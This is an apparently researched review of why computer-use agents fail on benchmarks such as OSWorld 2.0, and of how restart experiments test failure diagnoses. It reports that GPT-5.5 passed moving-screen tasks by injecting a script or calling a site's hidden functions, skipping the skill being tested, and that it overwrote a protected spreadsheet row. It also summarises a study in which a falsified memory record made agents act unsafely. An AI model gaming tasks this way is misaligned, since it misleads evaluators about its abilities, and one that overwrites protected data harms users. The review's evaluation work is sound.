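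Newer systems score higher, though often under different conditions. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), a vendor's collection of reported results, lists partial scores of 70.6% for Claude Opus 5, 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. But Steel.dev, which also tracks the benchmark, notes that Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1's run, and that Astra's score covers only an offline subset. Reported scores for GPT-5.6 Sol also differ, with OpenAI giving 65.7% and Yutori 62.7%. Size alone doesn't guarantee a high score. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen-CUA-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, completed 21.2% of tasks, with a partial score of 53.3%.

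Combining the partial score with the completion rate shows how far the unfinished runs got. Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% on the workflows it didn't complete. Fable 5.1, which completed 41.7%, earned about 62% on the rest. If the changed conditions don't explain the difference, failed runs now end closer to the goal, where a single missing detail is more likely to cause the failure. The failure analyses below mostly cover the models of early and mid-2026. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

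### A reimbursement claim in 493 steps

In one workflow, the user has attended the NeurIPS conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to be reimbursed for registration, flights and accommodation. The receipts are in the user's email, the charges are in a bank account, and the rules are in a policy document. The agent also needs the user's employee number and cost center. The user doesn't give these in the instruction, but suggests looking at an earlier claim.

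At step 9 of the published run, the agent read the policy's account codes, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It opened two Airbnb receipts at steps 97 and 102, and the earlier claim at step 139. At step 249 it compared the receipts with the bank's records, and at step 274 it wrote a script to assemble three evidence documents. It began filling in the new claim around step 290, so it had to retain the account codes through about 280 steps of other work. It submitted the claim at step 492 and scored 0.76. The claim had errors in the location used for the daily allowance, and its attachments were missing some images.

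Suppose that one checkpoint requires a valid receipt for the stay in Menlo Park. These three invented runs all fail it:

| What happened to the information | What the agent did | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Never found | Never opened the Airbnb email | The receipt appears in no observation |
| Found and later lost | Opened the receipt at step 102, then left it out of the attachments at step 274 | The receipt appears at step 102, but not in the agent's later plans or notes |
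| Outdated | Saved the receipt at step 102 and attached it, although Airbnb emailed a corrected one at step 200 | The corrected receipt arrived after the agent last checked the inbox |

The final claim lacks a valid receipt in every case. An agent that knew the receipt was missing and submitted the claim anyway would produce the same result, but only that agent would have abandoned the subgoal. An agent that never found the receipt needs to search more thoroughly, one that lost it needs better notes, and one with an outdated copy needs to check the inbox again before submitting.

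To tell these cases apart, an analyst can find where the fact first appears in the observations, then check what the agent wrote about it. The Menlo Park receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights before fees and taxes, and a total of $2,353.99. If the agent noted $1,846.00 as the total, it misread the receipt rather than losing the correct amount later. If it noted the right total, the analyst can look for the last step where the agent used it, and for any later change in the source.

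The published account of the real run doesn't establish why the allowance location was wrong. The researchers attribute the lost points to the difficulty of reading exact rules and carrying them through 490 steps, so the agent could have either misread the rule or forgotten it.

### Requirements that change during the run

An agent's use of outdated information is especially easy to mistake for carelessness. In another workflow, the agent fills in a purchase-order form according to a manager's rules in a team chat. While it works, new messages make an exception for a camera, raise the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and change the approved hardware vendor. An agent that followed the original rules perfectly would submit an incorrect form, and an analyst who compared the form only with the final rules might conclude that the agent had ignored the budget.

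The chat messages trigger notifications in the corner of the screen, so the agent can see evidence of a change without opening the chat. Overlooking a notification is a perception error. If the agent reads the new message but leaves the old entries in the form, it has failed to apply information it already had. In the observed runs, agents often stuck with an early decision despite later evidence against it.

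Three models failed this workflow in different ways. Opus 4.7 kept the form's structure intact but missed a late approval involving Salesforce. MiniMax M3 missed the same approval, listed rejected items and changed a row it should have left alone. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote the protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. This error would have damaged the form even if no message had arrived during the run.

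### Handled, Blocked and Untested

The researchers tagged each workflow with the difficulties it contains. The 108 workflows have 290 tags between them, or about 2.7 each, so a low score on workflows with a given tag may have another cause. To address this, the researchers examined the runs of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and gave each run one of three labels for each difficulty:

- **Handled** means that the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it, possibly through a legitimate workaround.
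- **Blocked** means that the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it.
- **Untested** means that the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for an unrelated reason, or took a shortcut past it.

A run can lose points even when the agent handles a difficulty. In a visa application, Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 but the program cost $18,000. It asked the user for a new certificate, checked it and submitted the application. The run still lost points because the checker compared answers incorrectly.

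An agent can also score well without facing the difficulty a task is meant to test. One task uses Chrome's dinosaur game to test whether an agent can respond to a moving screen. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by adding a script to the page to read the pixels and press the keys. The researchers labeled that run Untested. In a hotel-booking task with a moving pop-up, GPT-5.5 called the site's hidden functions directly and opened the checkout page without using the room controls. These runs appear to be two of its three full successes on the six moving-screen tasks.

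The table gives each model's partial score followed by its completion rate, before any correction for these effects.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required information that the instruction doesn't state | 43 | 50.4% / 18.6% | 47.3% / 14.0% |
| Many items to track | 43 | 52.5% / 11.6% | 50.6% / 14.0% |
| Conflicting or outdated sources | 39 | 48.0% / 15.4% | 51.4% / 20.5% |
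| New information during the run | 10 | 45.1% / 30.0% | 46.2% / 30.0% |
| Facts spread over several sources | 46 | 52.9% / 13.0% | 52.4% / 13.0% |
| Visual or spatial precision | 45 | 43.9% / 13.3% | 51.2% / 11.1% |
| Editing images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 | 44.0% / 13.3% | 47.0% / 6.7% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 43.2% / 9.1% | 37.5% / 9.1% |
| A moving screen | 6 | 36.1% / 33.3% | 57.8% / 50.0% |
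| A need to ask the user | 6 | 52.0% / 16.7% | 43.1% / 16.7% |
| All tasks | 108 | 49.1% / 13.9% | 49.5% / 13.0% |

The researchers conclude that failures concentrate in the first four rows of the table, where the agent has to recover information or keep it up to date. They also call these the lowest-scoring difficulties, but the scores in the table don't support that. Opus 4.7's partial scores on tasks with unstated information and on tasks with many items were higher than its overall partial score. Each model completed three of the ten tasks with new information, more than twice its overall completion rate. The conclusion therefore must depend on how often the researchers labeled runs Blocked, which requires a judgment about cause.

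### Five recurring failure modes

The researchers also describe failure patterns across the runs of all the models they tested, but they don't estimate how often each one occurs. Some agents missed information from the instruction, the environment or the user, acted on a screen that had already changed, misunderstood specialist material, submitted work without checking it, or forgot facts they had gathered early.

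The patterns overlap. The reimbursement run may be an example of both poor verification and forgetting, since a careful check before submission might have exposed a lost detail. Losing the detail would still be the first causal error.

A click based on an outdated screenshot can easily look like a grounding error. In the hotel-booking task, some agents correctly located the pop-up's "Close" button and clicked there, but the pop-up had already moved. The agent needs a shorter delay between the screenshot and the click, because a model that estimated coordinates more precisely would also have missed.

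GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code or direct file changes in 77 of its 108 runs, and the researchers found it weaker when a requirement appeared only in the visible workflow. Opus 4.7 used the screen more, and its failures more often came after long, persistent work in which it gradually got exact details wrong.

### What agents spend their steps on

The researchers divided the runs of five models into five-step windows and classified the activity in each. Locating things on the screen took up 15.5%, working out how to use tools 13.8%, extracting information 12.8%, and verification 9.8%. Error recovery and repair together stayed below 7% for every model, and goal drift almost never exceeded 2%.

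The last figure measures how much visible activity looks like drift, so a low value doesn't mean that drift rarely causes failure. If an agent in a 300-step run turns toward the wrong aim in one of the 60 windows and then works on that aim efficiently, drift takes up only 1.7% of the run. The other windows contain ordinary reading, clicking and checking. Forgetting is even harder to count this way, because an agent that forgets a requirement doesn't act on it.

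A different analysis in the same study produced much higher figures. GPT-5.5 labeled whole runs based on structured reports, and people verified the labels. It found "planning or goal drift" in 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, 48% of GPT-5.5's, 54% of Opus 4.7's and 82% of MiniMax M3's. The label is broader than goal drift, since it also covers losing a constraint, working on the wrong file and following an inconsistent plan. The reports included the final scores, which may have made mistakes easier to find in failed runs. The percentages also count any run in which drift was present, so they don't measure how often it caused a failure either.

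Visible drift can also be harmless. Dong found that on OSWorld-Pro, Claude Opus 5 occasionally took more than 50 steps unrelated to any subgoal, yet still completed every subgoal.

The low share for repair is also hard to interpret. An agent can only repair an error it has detected, so the bottleneck may be detection, although the researchers expect large gains from agents that monitor and correct themselves more.

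### Keeping the task's state outside the agent

One way to prevent losses is to store facts outside the agent's growing history. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) divides the work among three roles, usually filled by the same model. A manager keeps a list of requirements, files and facts, each marked completed, pending, blocked or untrusted, and assigns one subtask at a time. An executor carries out the subtask without seeing the earlier history. An auditor, which may inspect the computer but not change it, then checks the result. The manager marks an item as completed only if the auditor's evidence supports it, regardless of what the executor reports.

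In the reimbursement task, such a list could hold the account codes from the moment the agent read them until it filled in the claim. It could also prevent the agent from destroying information. In a spreadsheet task from another benchmark, WeaveBench, an agent had to document formula errors before fixing them. Without the harness, it changed the file too early and could no longer capture all the evidence. When the agent used the harness, the missing evidence stayed on the list as a pending requirement, and the agent collected it before making the repair. The score rose from 0.45 to 0.87.

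On OSWorld 2.0, the harness raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's completion rate from 2.8% to 8.3% (from three tasks to nine) and its partial score from 21.5% to 35.2%. On a subset of 34 tasks, Opus 4.7 completed seven without the harness and 12 with it, gaining eight and losing three. By McNemar's test, chance could easily produce a split of eight to three.

Factors other than better record-keeping may also have contributed to these gains. The harness could run terminal commands, while the baseline agents worked through the screen. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, Qwen's baseline ran with extended reasoning turned off, whereas Ma and colleagues set it to maximum effort. They also used Qwen to simulate the user and do the model-based part of the grading, while the official results used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. Their comparison on WeaveBench is cleaner because Qwen ran in Claude Code both with and without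 the harness. The share of tasks passed rose from 51.8% without it to 80.7% with it.

The gains on OSWorld 2.0 also suggest that several things changed at once. Qwen's partial score rose most on the six moving-screen tasks, from zero to 50%. A list of facts doesn't help an agent deal with a moving pop-up, so terminal access or stronger reasoning probably helped more there. On tasks with unstated information, the score rose 12.5 points, slightly less than the overall gain of 13.7. A list preserves a fact only after the agent has found it, which may be why these tasks didn't benefit more.

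The harness can also preserve outdated information. Ma and colleagues found that when a user's new information didn't replace old evidence, the auditor could confirm a state that was no longer correct. They also found many failures in which the agent understood the relevant evidence but put the answer in the wrong place, saved it at the wrong point or didn't submit it properly. The final state then lacks the required result, just as if the agent had never found the information.

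## Testing a diagnosis by changing the run

A failure label is a causal claim. Saying that an agent sent the coffee filters home because it misread the address implies that it would probably have sent them to the office if it had read the address correctly. The record shows only that the misreading came before the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that such a claim needs an experiment in which the analyst restores the computer to its state before the suspected step, changes one thing, and lets the same agent continue.

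Few studies test a diagnosis by changing the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from there, and the other found three.

### What a restart has to control

The analyst needs to compare the altered restart with an unchanged one, because an agent that fails a task once may complete it on the next try, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found on OSWorld. If unchanged restarts succeed 30% of the time, one altered restart has a 30% chance of succeeding even if the change does nothing. The analyst therefore needs several restarts of each kind. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes ReplayRCA, a method that compares a changed action with a repeat of the original action from the same restored state. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026)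 has the agent choose again at one step and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts, though its validation used only synthetic cases with known causes.

A successful restart also doesn't prove that the analyst found the right step. *Lost in Recovery* restarted failed OSWorld runs of EvoCUA-32B, an open-source agent, without giving it any diagnosis. Restarting one step before the error worked better than starting the task over, especially when the agent had few tries. But restarting from a randomly chosen earlier step also worked better than starting over. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates that expected success would rise from 0.44 to 0.57 if failing runs were restarted at the measured restart point, and to 0.56 if they were restarted at the decisive step.

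Restoring the computer exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated benchmark whose tools failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. The test used no language model and the final scores never changed, so the effect on real agents is unknown. Still, an analyst who compares restored copies only with each other could miss such a fault.

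The restart must also begin before the mistake leads to an action that can't be undone. If the agent has already placed the order, correcting its belief about the address won't change where the parcel is sent.

### Separating a misread screen from a dropped subgoal

To find out whether an agent misread the screen or dropped part of its task, an analyst could restart the run and correct the agent's belief about the current state, repeat its goal, do both, or do neither. In the coffee example, each restart would begin at the checkout page with the home address ticked.

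| Change | Message to the agent | Expected result if it misread the address | Expected result if it dropped the office subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | "You are on the checkout page" | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| State only | "The home address is selected" | Mostly succeeds | Mostly fails |
| Goal only | "Send the order to the office" | Mostly fails | Mostly succeeds |
| Both | Both of the messages above | Mostly succeeds | Mostly succeeds |

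If only the combined message helps, the agent needed both pieces of information. If none of the messages helps, the cause is probably something else, such as a click that keeps missing the office address.

Suppose the analyst runs 20 restarts of each kind, and the agent succeeds in four with neither message, 15 with the state, six with the goal and 16 with both. In percentages, the effects are:

State effect = 75 − 20 = 55 points

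Goal effect = 30 − 20 = 10 points

Interaction = 80 − 75 − 30 + 20 = −5 points

The interaction is the success rate with both messages, minus the rates with each one alone, plus the rate with neither. A large positive value would mean the messages work much better together. Here the state message accounts for nearly all of the improvement, which supports the diagnosis of a misread address. Fisher's exact test shows that a gap as large as four against 15 would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. The gap of four against six could easily be chance.

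The effects of the state message and the goal message are hard to separate. Telling the agent that the home address is selected may remind it that the address matters, and repeating the goal may make it look at the address again. To reduce this overlap, the state message could describe the whole page and the goal message could repeat the whole instruction. The apparent source of a message can also affect how the agent responds. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a model explicitly corrected wrong claims from its own reasoning 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were presented, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. All four messages should therefore reach the agent in the same way.

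No published study appears to have tested all four conditions on failed WebArena or OSWorld runs, but several have made part of the comparison. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tested the state correction on agents in simulated physical spaces. Success rose markedly when the researchers added a description of the true state to the agent's history. This shows that false beliefs were causing some of the failures, but without a goal-only condition it doesn't show whether a reminder would have helped as well.

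*StateWise* (2026) changed one record in an agent's memory across 150 cases and kept everything else fixed. Replacing the correct record with a false one raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 42.7%. Deleting the false record lowered the rate to 9.3% but did little to restore task completion, because the agent still lacked the information it needed.

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) turns off the reminders its desktop agent normally gets about remaining steps, unsaved work and repeated failures, along with a briefing that the software keeps repeating. This lowered the agent's score on 93 OSWorld tasks involving several programs by 5.5 or 6.6 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Because the test removed the reminders and the briefing together, it doesn't separate the effect of knowing the state from that of remembering the task.

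*LUMINA* (2026) has the closest design. It gives agents perfect state tracking, perfect planning, both or neither. It can also delete the earlier history when the agent has the true state, which brings the number of configurations to six. However, a plan gives the agent steps to follow as well as a reminder of its goal, so it would help an agent that remembered the goal but didn't know how to reach it, while a reminder alone would not.

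### Restarting 144 failed OSWorld runs

Zhang and colleagues ran the most relevant restart experiments on OSWorld, using the 144 failed runs of Claude 4.5 Sonnet that they had labeled with root causes. In one experiment, they replayed each run to just before the root error and had Claude continue from there. In another, Claude continued from the end of the failed 50-step run. The table shows the number of tasks completed, converted from their percentages.

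| What the agent received | Restarted before the root error | Continued after step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| History only | 20 (13.9%) | 18 (12.5%) |
| History and a request to diagnose itself | 22 (15.3%) | 20 (13.9%) |
| Machine diagnosis | 41 (28.5%) | 31 (21.5%) |
| Machine diagnosis and memory of earlier cases | 43 (29.9%) | 37 (25.7%) |
| Human diagnosis | 46 (31.9%) | 42 (29.2%) |

The full automatic method, which combines a machine diagnosis with memory, more than doubled the number of recoveries in both experiments. This is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the 43 tasks the method completed and the 20 completed with history only had no overlap, McNemar's statistic would be (43 − 20)² / (43 + 20) = 8.4, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. The gap of three tasks between the full method and the human diagnosis is too small to show that either is better.

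The diagnoses may not have caused the improvement, because agents with a diagnosis also received extra help reading the screen. After each action, the software gave them a description of the screen, its text, and the predicted coordinates of the next target. The history-only agent got none of this. An agent that had misread a label or missed a button could have succeeded because of this help even if its diagnosis was wrong. The prompt for diagnosed agents also included instructions to look for leftover effects of the failed attempt and to save their changes.

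The restart points also differed. In the first experiment, agents given only a machine diagnosis restarted before the step it identified as the cause of the failure, while all the others restarted before the step that people had chosen. Continuing from step 50 removes this difference, but the extra screen-reading help remains. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the first experiment as a comparison of whole packages rather than of diagnoses.

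The history-only condition also differed from an unchanged restart, because its prompt included a notice that the agent had failed, a list of its earlier actions and an instruction to work out what had gone wrong. Some of the 20 recoveries in this condition may be tasks that Claude would have completed on any second attempt, and others may have resulted from the notice of failure.

The low accuracy of the machine diagnoses is another reason for doubt. They identified both the step and the subtype correctly in only 28 of the 144 runs, yet they led to 41 recoveries, compared with 46 for the human diagnoses. Either a roughly correct diagnosis is nearly as useful as an exact one, or much of the gain came from the other parts of the intervention.

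Even with a human diagnosis, 98 of the 144 restarts failed. A judge compared each new run with the human label and found that the agent had repaired the original error in 75 of them. In the other 69, it apparently made the same mistake again or never got past it. And because only 46 runs succeeded, at least 29 runs repaired the error and failed anyway. With history only, the agent repaired the original error in 31 runs. (The paper also reports how many repaired runs then made a new critical error. In nine of the ten conditions that number equals the number of successes, so the column is probably mislabeled.)

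Some tasks were also poor tests of a diagnosis. In ten of the 144 runs, the task or its scoring was faulty, so a better attempt might still have scored zero. Another 19 runs had tasks that were impossible by design. A diagnosis can give away the answer to these tasks, because an agent that learns the task is impossible only has to declare it infeasible. The paper doesn't report how many recoveries came from these 19 runs.

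The main limitation in distinguishing misread screens from dropped subgoals is that each diagnosis included both the evidence and the correct action. In the line chart case, the human annotators noted that "Points Only" was highlighted and told the agent to select "Points and Lines" before continuing. That advice would help equally whether the agent had misread the highlight or forgotten that the chart needed lines, so a successful restart would fit either explanation.

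### A state record and written guidance on WebArena-Lite

Gan and colleagues tested two kinds of help on the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks. One of them, a structured memory kept by the agent, is closest to correcting the agent's believed state. With a budget of 25 actions, a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, completed 23 tasks without the memory and 31 with it.

The record lists obstacles and next steps as well as the believed state, so an improvement in the agent's performance could come from the description of the page or from the reminder of what was left to do. The model also wrote the record itself, so the record could contain the model's misreadings.

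The size of the gain is uncertain too. The published totals don't show how many tasks the agent gained and how many it lost. If it gained eight and lost none, McNemar's statistic would be 8, which is clearly significant. If the two versions solved entirely different tasks, it would be only 64 / 54, or about 1.2. The scores are also not corrected for checker errors, which could account for part of the difference.

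The other intervention, Guide Text, described routes and required fields. With a budget of 25 actions, GPT-5.5 gained 20 tasks and lost 14 when given the guide, a net gain of six. If the guide had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 39% of the time (p = .392).

The gains and losses form a plausible pattern. The agent completed five more tasks that required an action on the site and three more that mixed actions with finding information, but two fewer that only required finding information. It gained four tasks on the store's management site, where the routes are stable, and lost two on the map site. In one of the losses, the agent had to find an RSS feed token, but the guide directed it to a page for a different kind of token. An analyst who saw only that run might wrongly conclude that the agent had changed its task.

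The results at 15 actions include an accidental control group of 22 tasks that had no guide, so the agent worked without guidance in both settings. Two of these tasks still changed outcome (9%), one in each direction, compared with 11 of the 143 tasks that had a guide (8%). Ordinary variation between runs could therefore produce many of the changes that an analyst might credit to the guide, though the numbers are small. Gan and colleagues also warn that some outcomes may have changed for other reasons, since one task may have started with state left over from an earlier run and one guide may have given away part of an answer.

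### Screenshots from earlier runs

If agents fail because they misread screens, showing them relevant screenshots might help. Choi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4-mini on 316 OSWorld tasks. The screenshots came from recorded runs of other tasks and showed how someone had acted in a similar situation. They contained no information about the agent's own screen, so the experiment tests whether examples help, not whether correcting the agent's mistaken beliefs would.

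A language model then labeled the failed runs for cognitive failures, misread states, grounding errors and hidden operation blindness, in which the agent misses an operation that isn't visible, such as a command inside a menu or a keyboard shortcut. One run could have several labels.

| Version | Tasks completed | Cognitive failure | Misread state | Hidden operation | Grounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
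| No memory | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| Full system (AGMem) | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

With full screenshots, the agent misread the state slightly less often but missed hidden operations and click targets more often. Choi and colleagues suggest that the screenshots helped it understand the general situation but also added irrelevant detail. In one task, it had to add a "dissolve" transition to a slide, using a panel that opens from an icon at the side of the window. An example screenshot can show the agent the right icon, but the icon is tiny and surrounded by other controls.

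To fix this, they store only the part of the screen that an action changed. The software compares the screenshots from before and after the action, draws a box around the difference, and expands the box to the smallest window or panel that contains it. In the slide example, the agent then gets a close-up of the icon and clicks the right place.

In addition to the crops, the full system searches only for examples that match the agent's current subtask and uses a separate model to check each proposed action for signs that the agent is already in an erroneous state. If the checker finds a problem, it blocks the action and retrieves examples of recovery. In the VLC task, where the agent missed the Play button and assumed the video was playing, the crops alone did not correct this mistake. With the checker, the agent reopened the window with a keyboard shortcut and completed the task.

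The share of runs labeled as misreading the state fell from 68.3% with the cropped version to 32.3% with the full system. Choi and colleagues credit the narrower search, but the full system also added the checker, which could explain much of the change. Success rose by only 1.4 percentage points, or about four tasks. If misreading the screen had caused the failure in most of the labeled runs, removing the label from more than a third of all runs should have produced many more successes. Many of the misreadings were probably harmless or came alongside another error that was enough to make the run fail.

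The labels may also be unreliable. Choi and colleagues don't report checking them against human judgments, and the labeling model had access to the memory files, which could reveal which version of the agent it was labeling. The fall in misread states with full screenshots, from 73.1% to 69.6%, is about 11 runs, a change that small inconsistencies in labeling could produce. The success rates don't depend on the labels, but they did not improve everywhere. On 50 browser tasks from another benchmark, WebForge, the agent completed one (2%) whether it ran with no memory, with full screenshots or with the full system.

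### Tutorials and real future screenshots

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tested how much a perfect world model would help agents. A world model predicts what the screen will look like after an action, so that an agent can compare its options before choosing. To give agents real screenshots instead of predictions, they carried out each proposed action in OSWorld's virtual machine, captured the screen, and restored the machine before trying the next option. The restored machine differed from the live one in fewer than 1% of the states in completed tasks. This suggests that restarts on OSWorld are practical, at least for tasks that don't depend on live websites.

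At each step the agent proposed three actions, and the same model, acting as a judge, picked one. The researchers ran this system with and without a tutorial for each of 360 tasks, and with and without real screenshots of the next two steps. The design resembles the four-way comparison, with a tutorial in place of the repeated goal and future screenshots in place of the corrected state. These are the average success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B over three runs:

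| What the judge saw | 15 steps, no tutorial | 15 steps, tutorial | 50 steps, no tutorial | 50 steps, tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen only | 43.8% | 51.7% | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Real screenshots of the next two steps | 48.0% | 51.6% | 50.6% | 57.7% |

Future screenshots raised success by three or four points without a tutorial, but by almost nothing with one. The benefits overlapped: the gain from using both was smaller than the sum of their separate gains, by about 4 points at 15 steps and 3 at 50. Tutorials usually describe what an action will do, which may leave little for the screenshots to add. Nguyen and colleagues tested only Qwen models, and stronger models or judges trained for this purpose might make better use of the screenshots.

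They then examined 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had seen real future screenshots. Gemini 3.8 Flash assigned each run a primary cause and any secondary causes from nine categories. The most common problem was failing to understand whether the task was complete, followed by misjudging progress. Misreading the current screen, a separate category, was less common.

In one run, the task was to reopen the last closed browser tab. The agent pressed the right shortcut and the tab came back, but the judge chose the same shortcut again instead of declaring the task done. In another, the agent had to change a program's minimum number of undo steps. The judge correctly noted from the screenshot that more scrolling had brought no visible progress, but wrongly recommended scrolling further.

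The exact ranking of causes is uncertain. The researchers created the categories after reading 30 tasks, and Gemini agreed with them on the primary cause in 90% of those same cases. They also checked 20 of its other labels and found them reasonable, but that check wasn't blind. The 2,116 failures come from only 360 tasks, so the same difficult tasks must appear repeatedly. An agent that stops too early may also have misread the screen, so misreading is no easier to separate from misjudging success here than in the other studies.

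The experiment shows that an accurate picture is not always enough to correct a false belief. If an analyst restarted the coffee order with a sharper screenshot and the agent still sent the filters to the home address, the original diagnosis, that the agent had misread the address, could still be right. A better test would tell the agent in words which address is selected, then check whether its next reasoning step reflects this.
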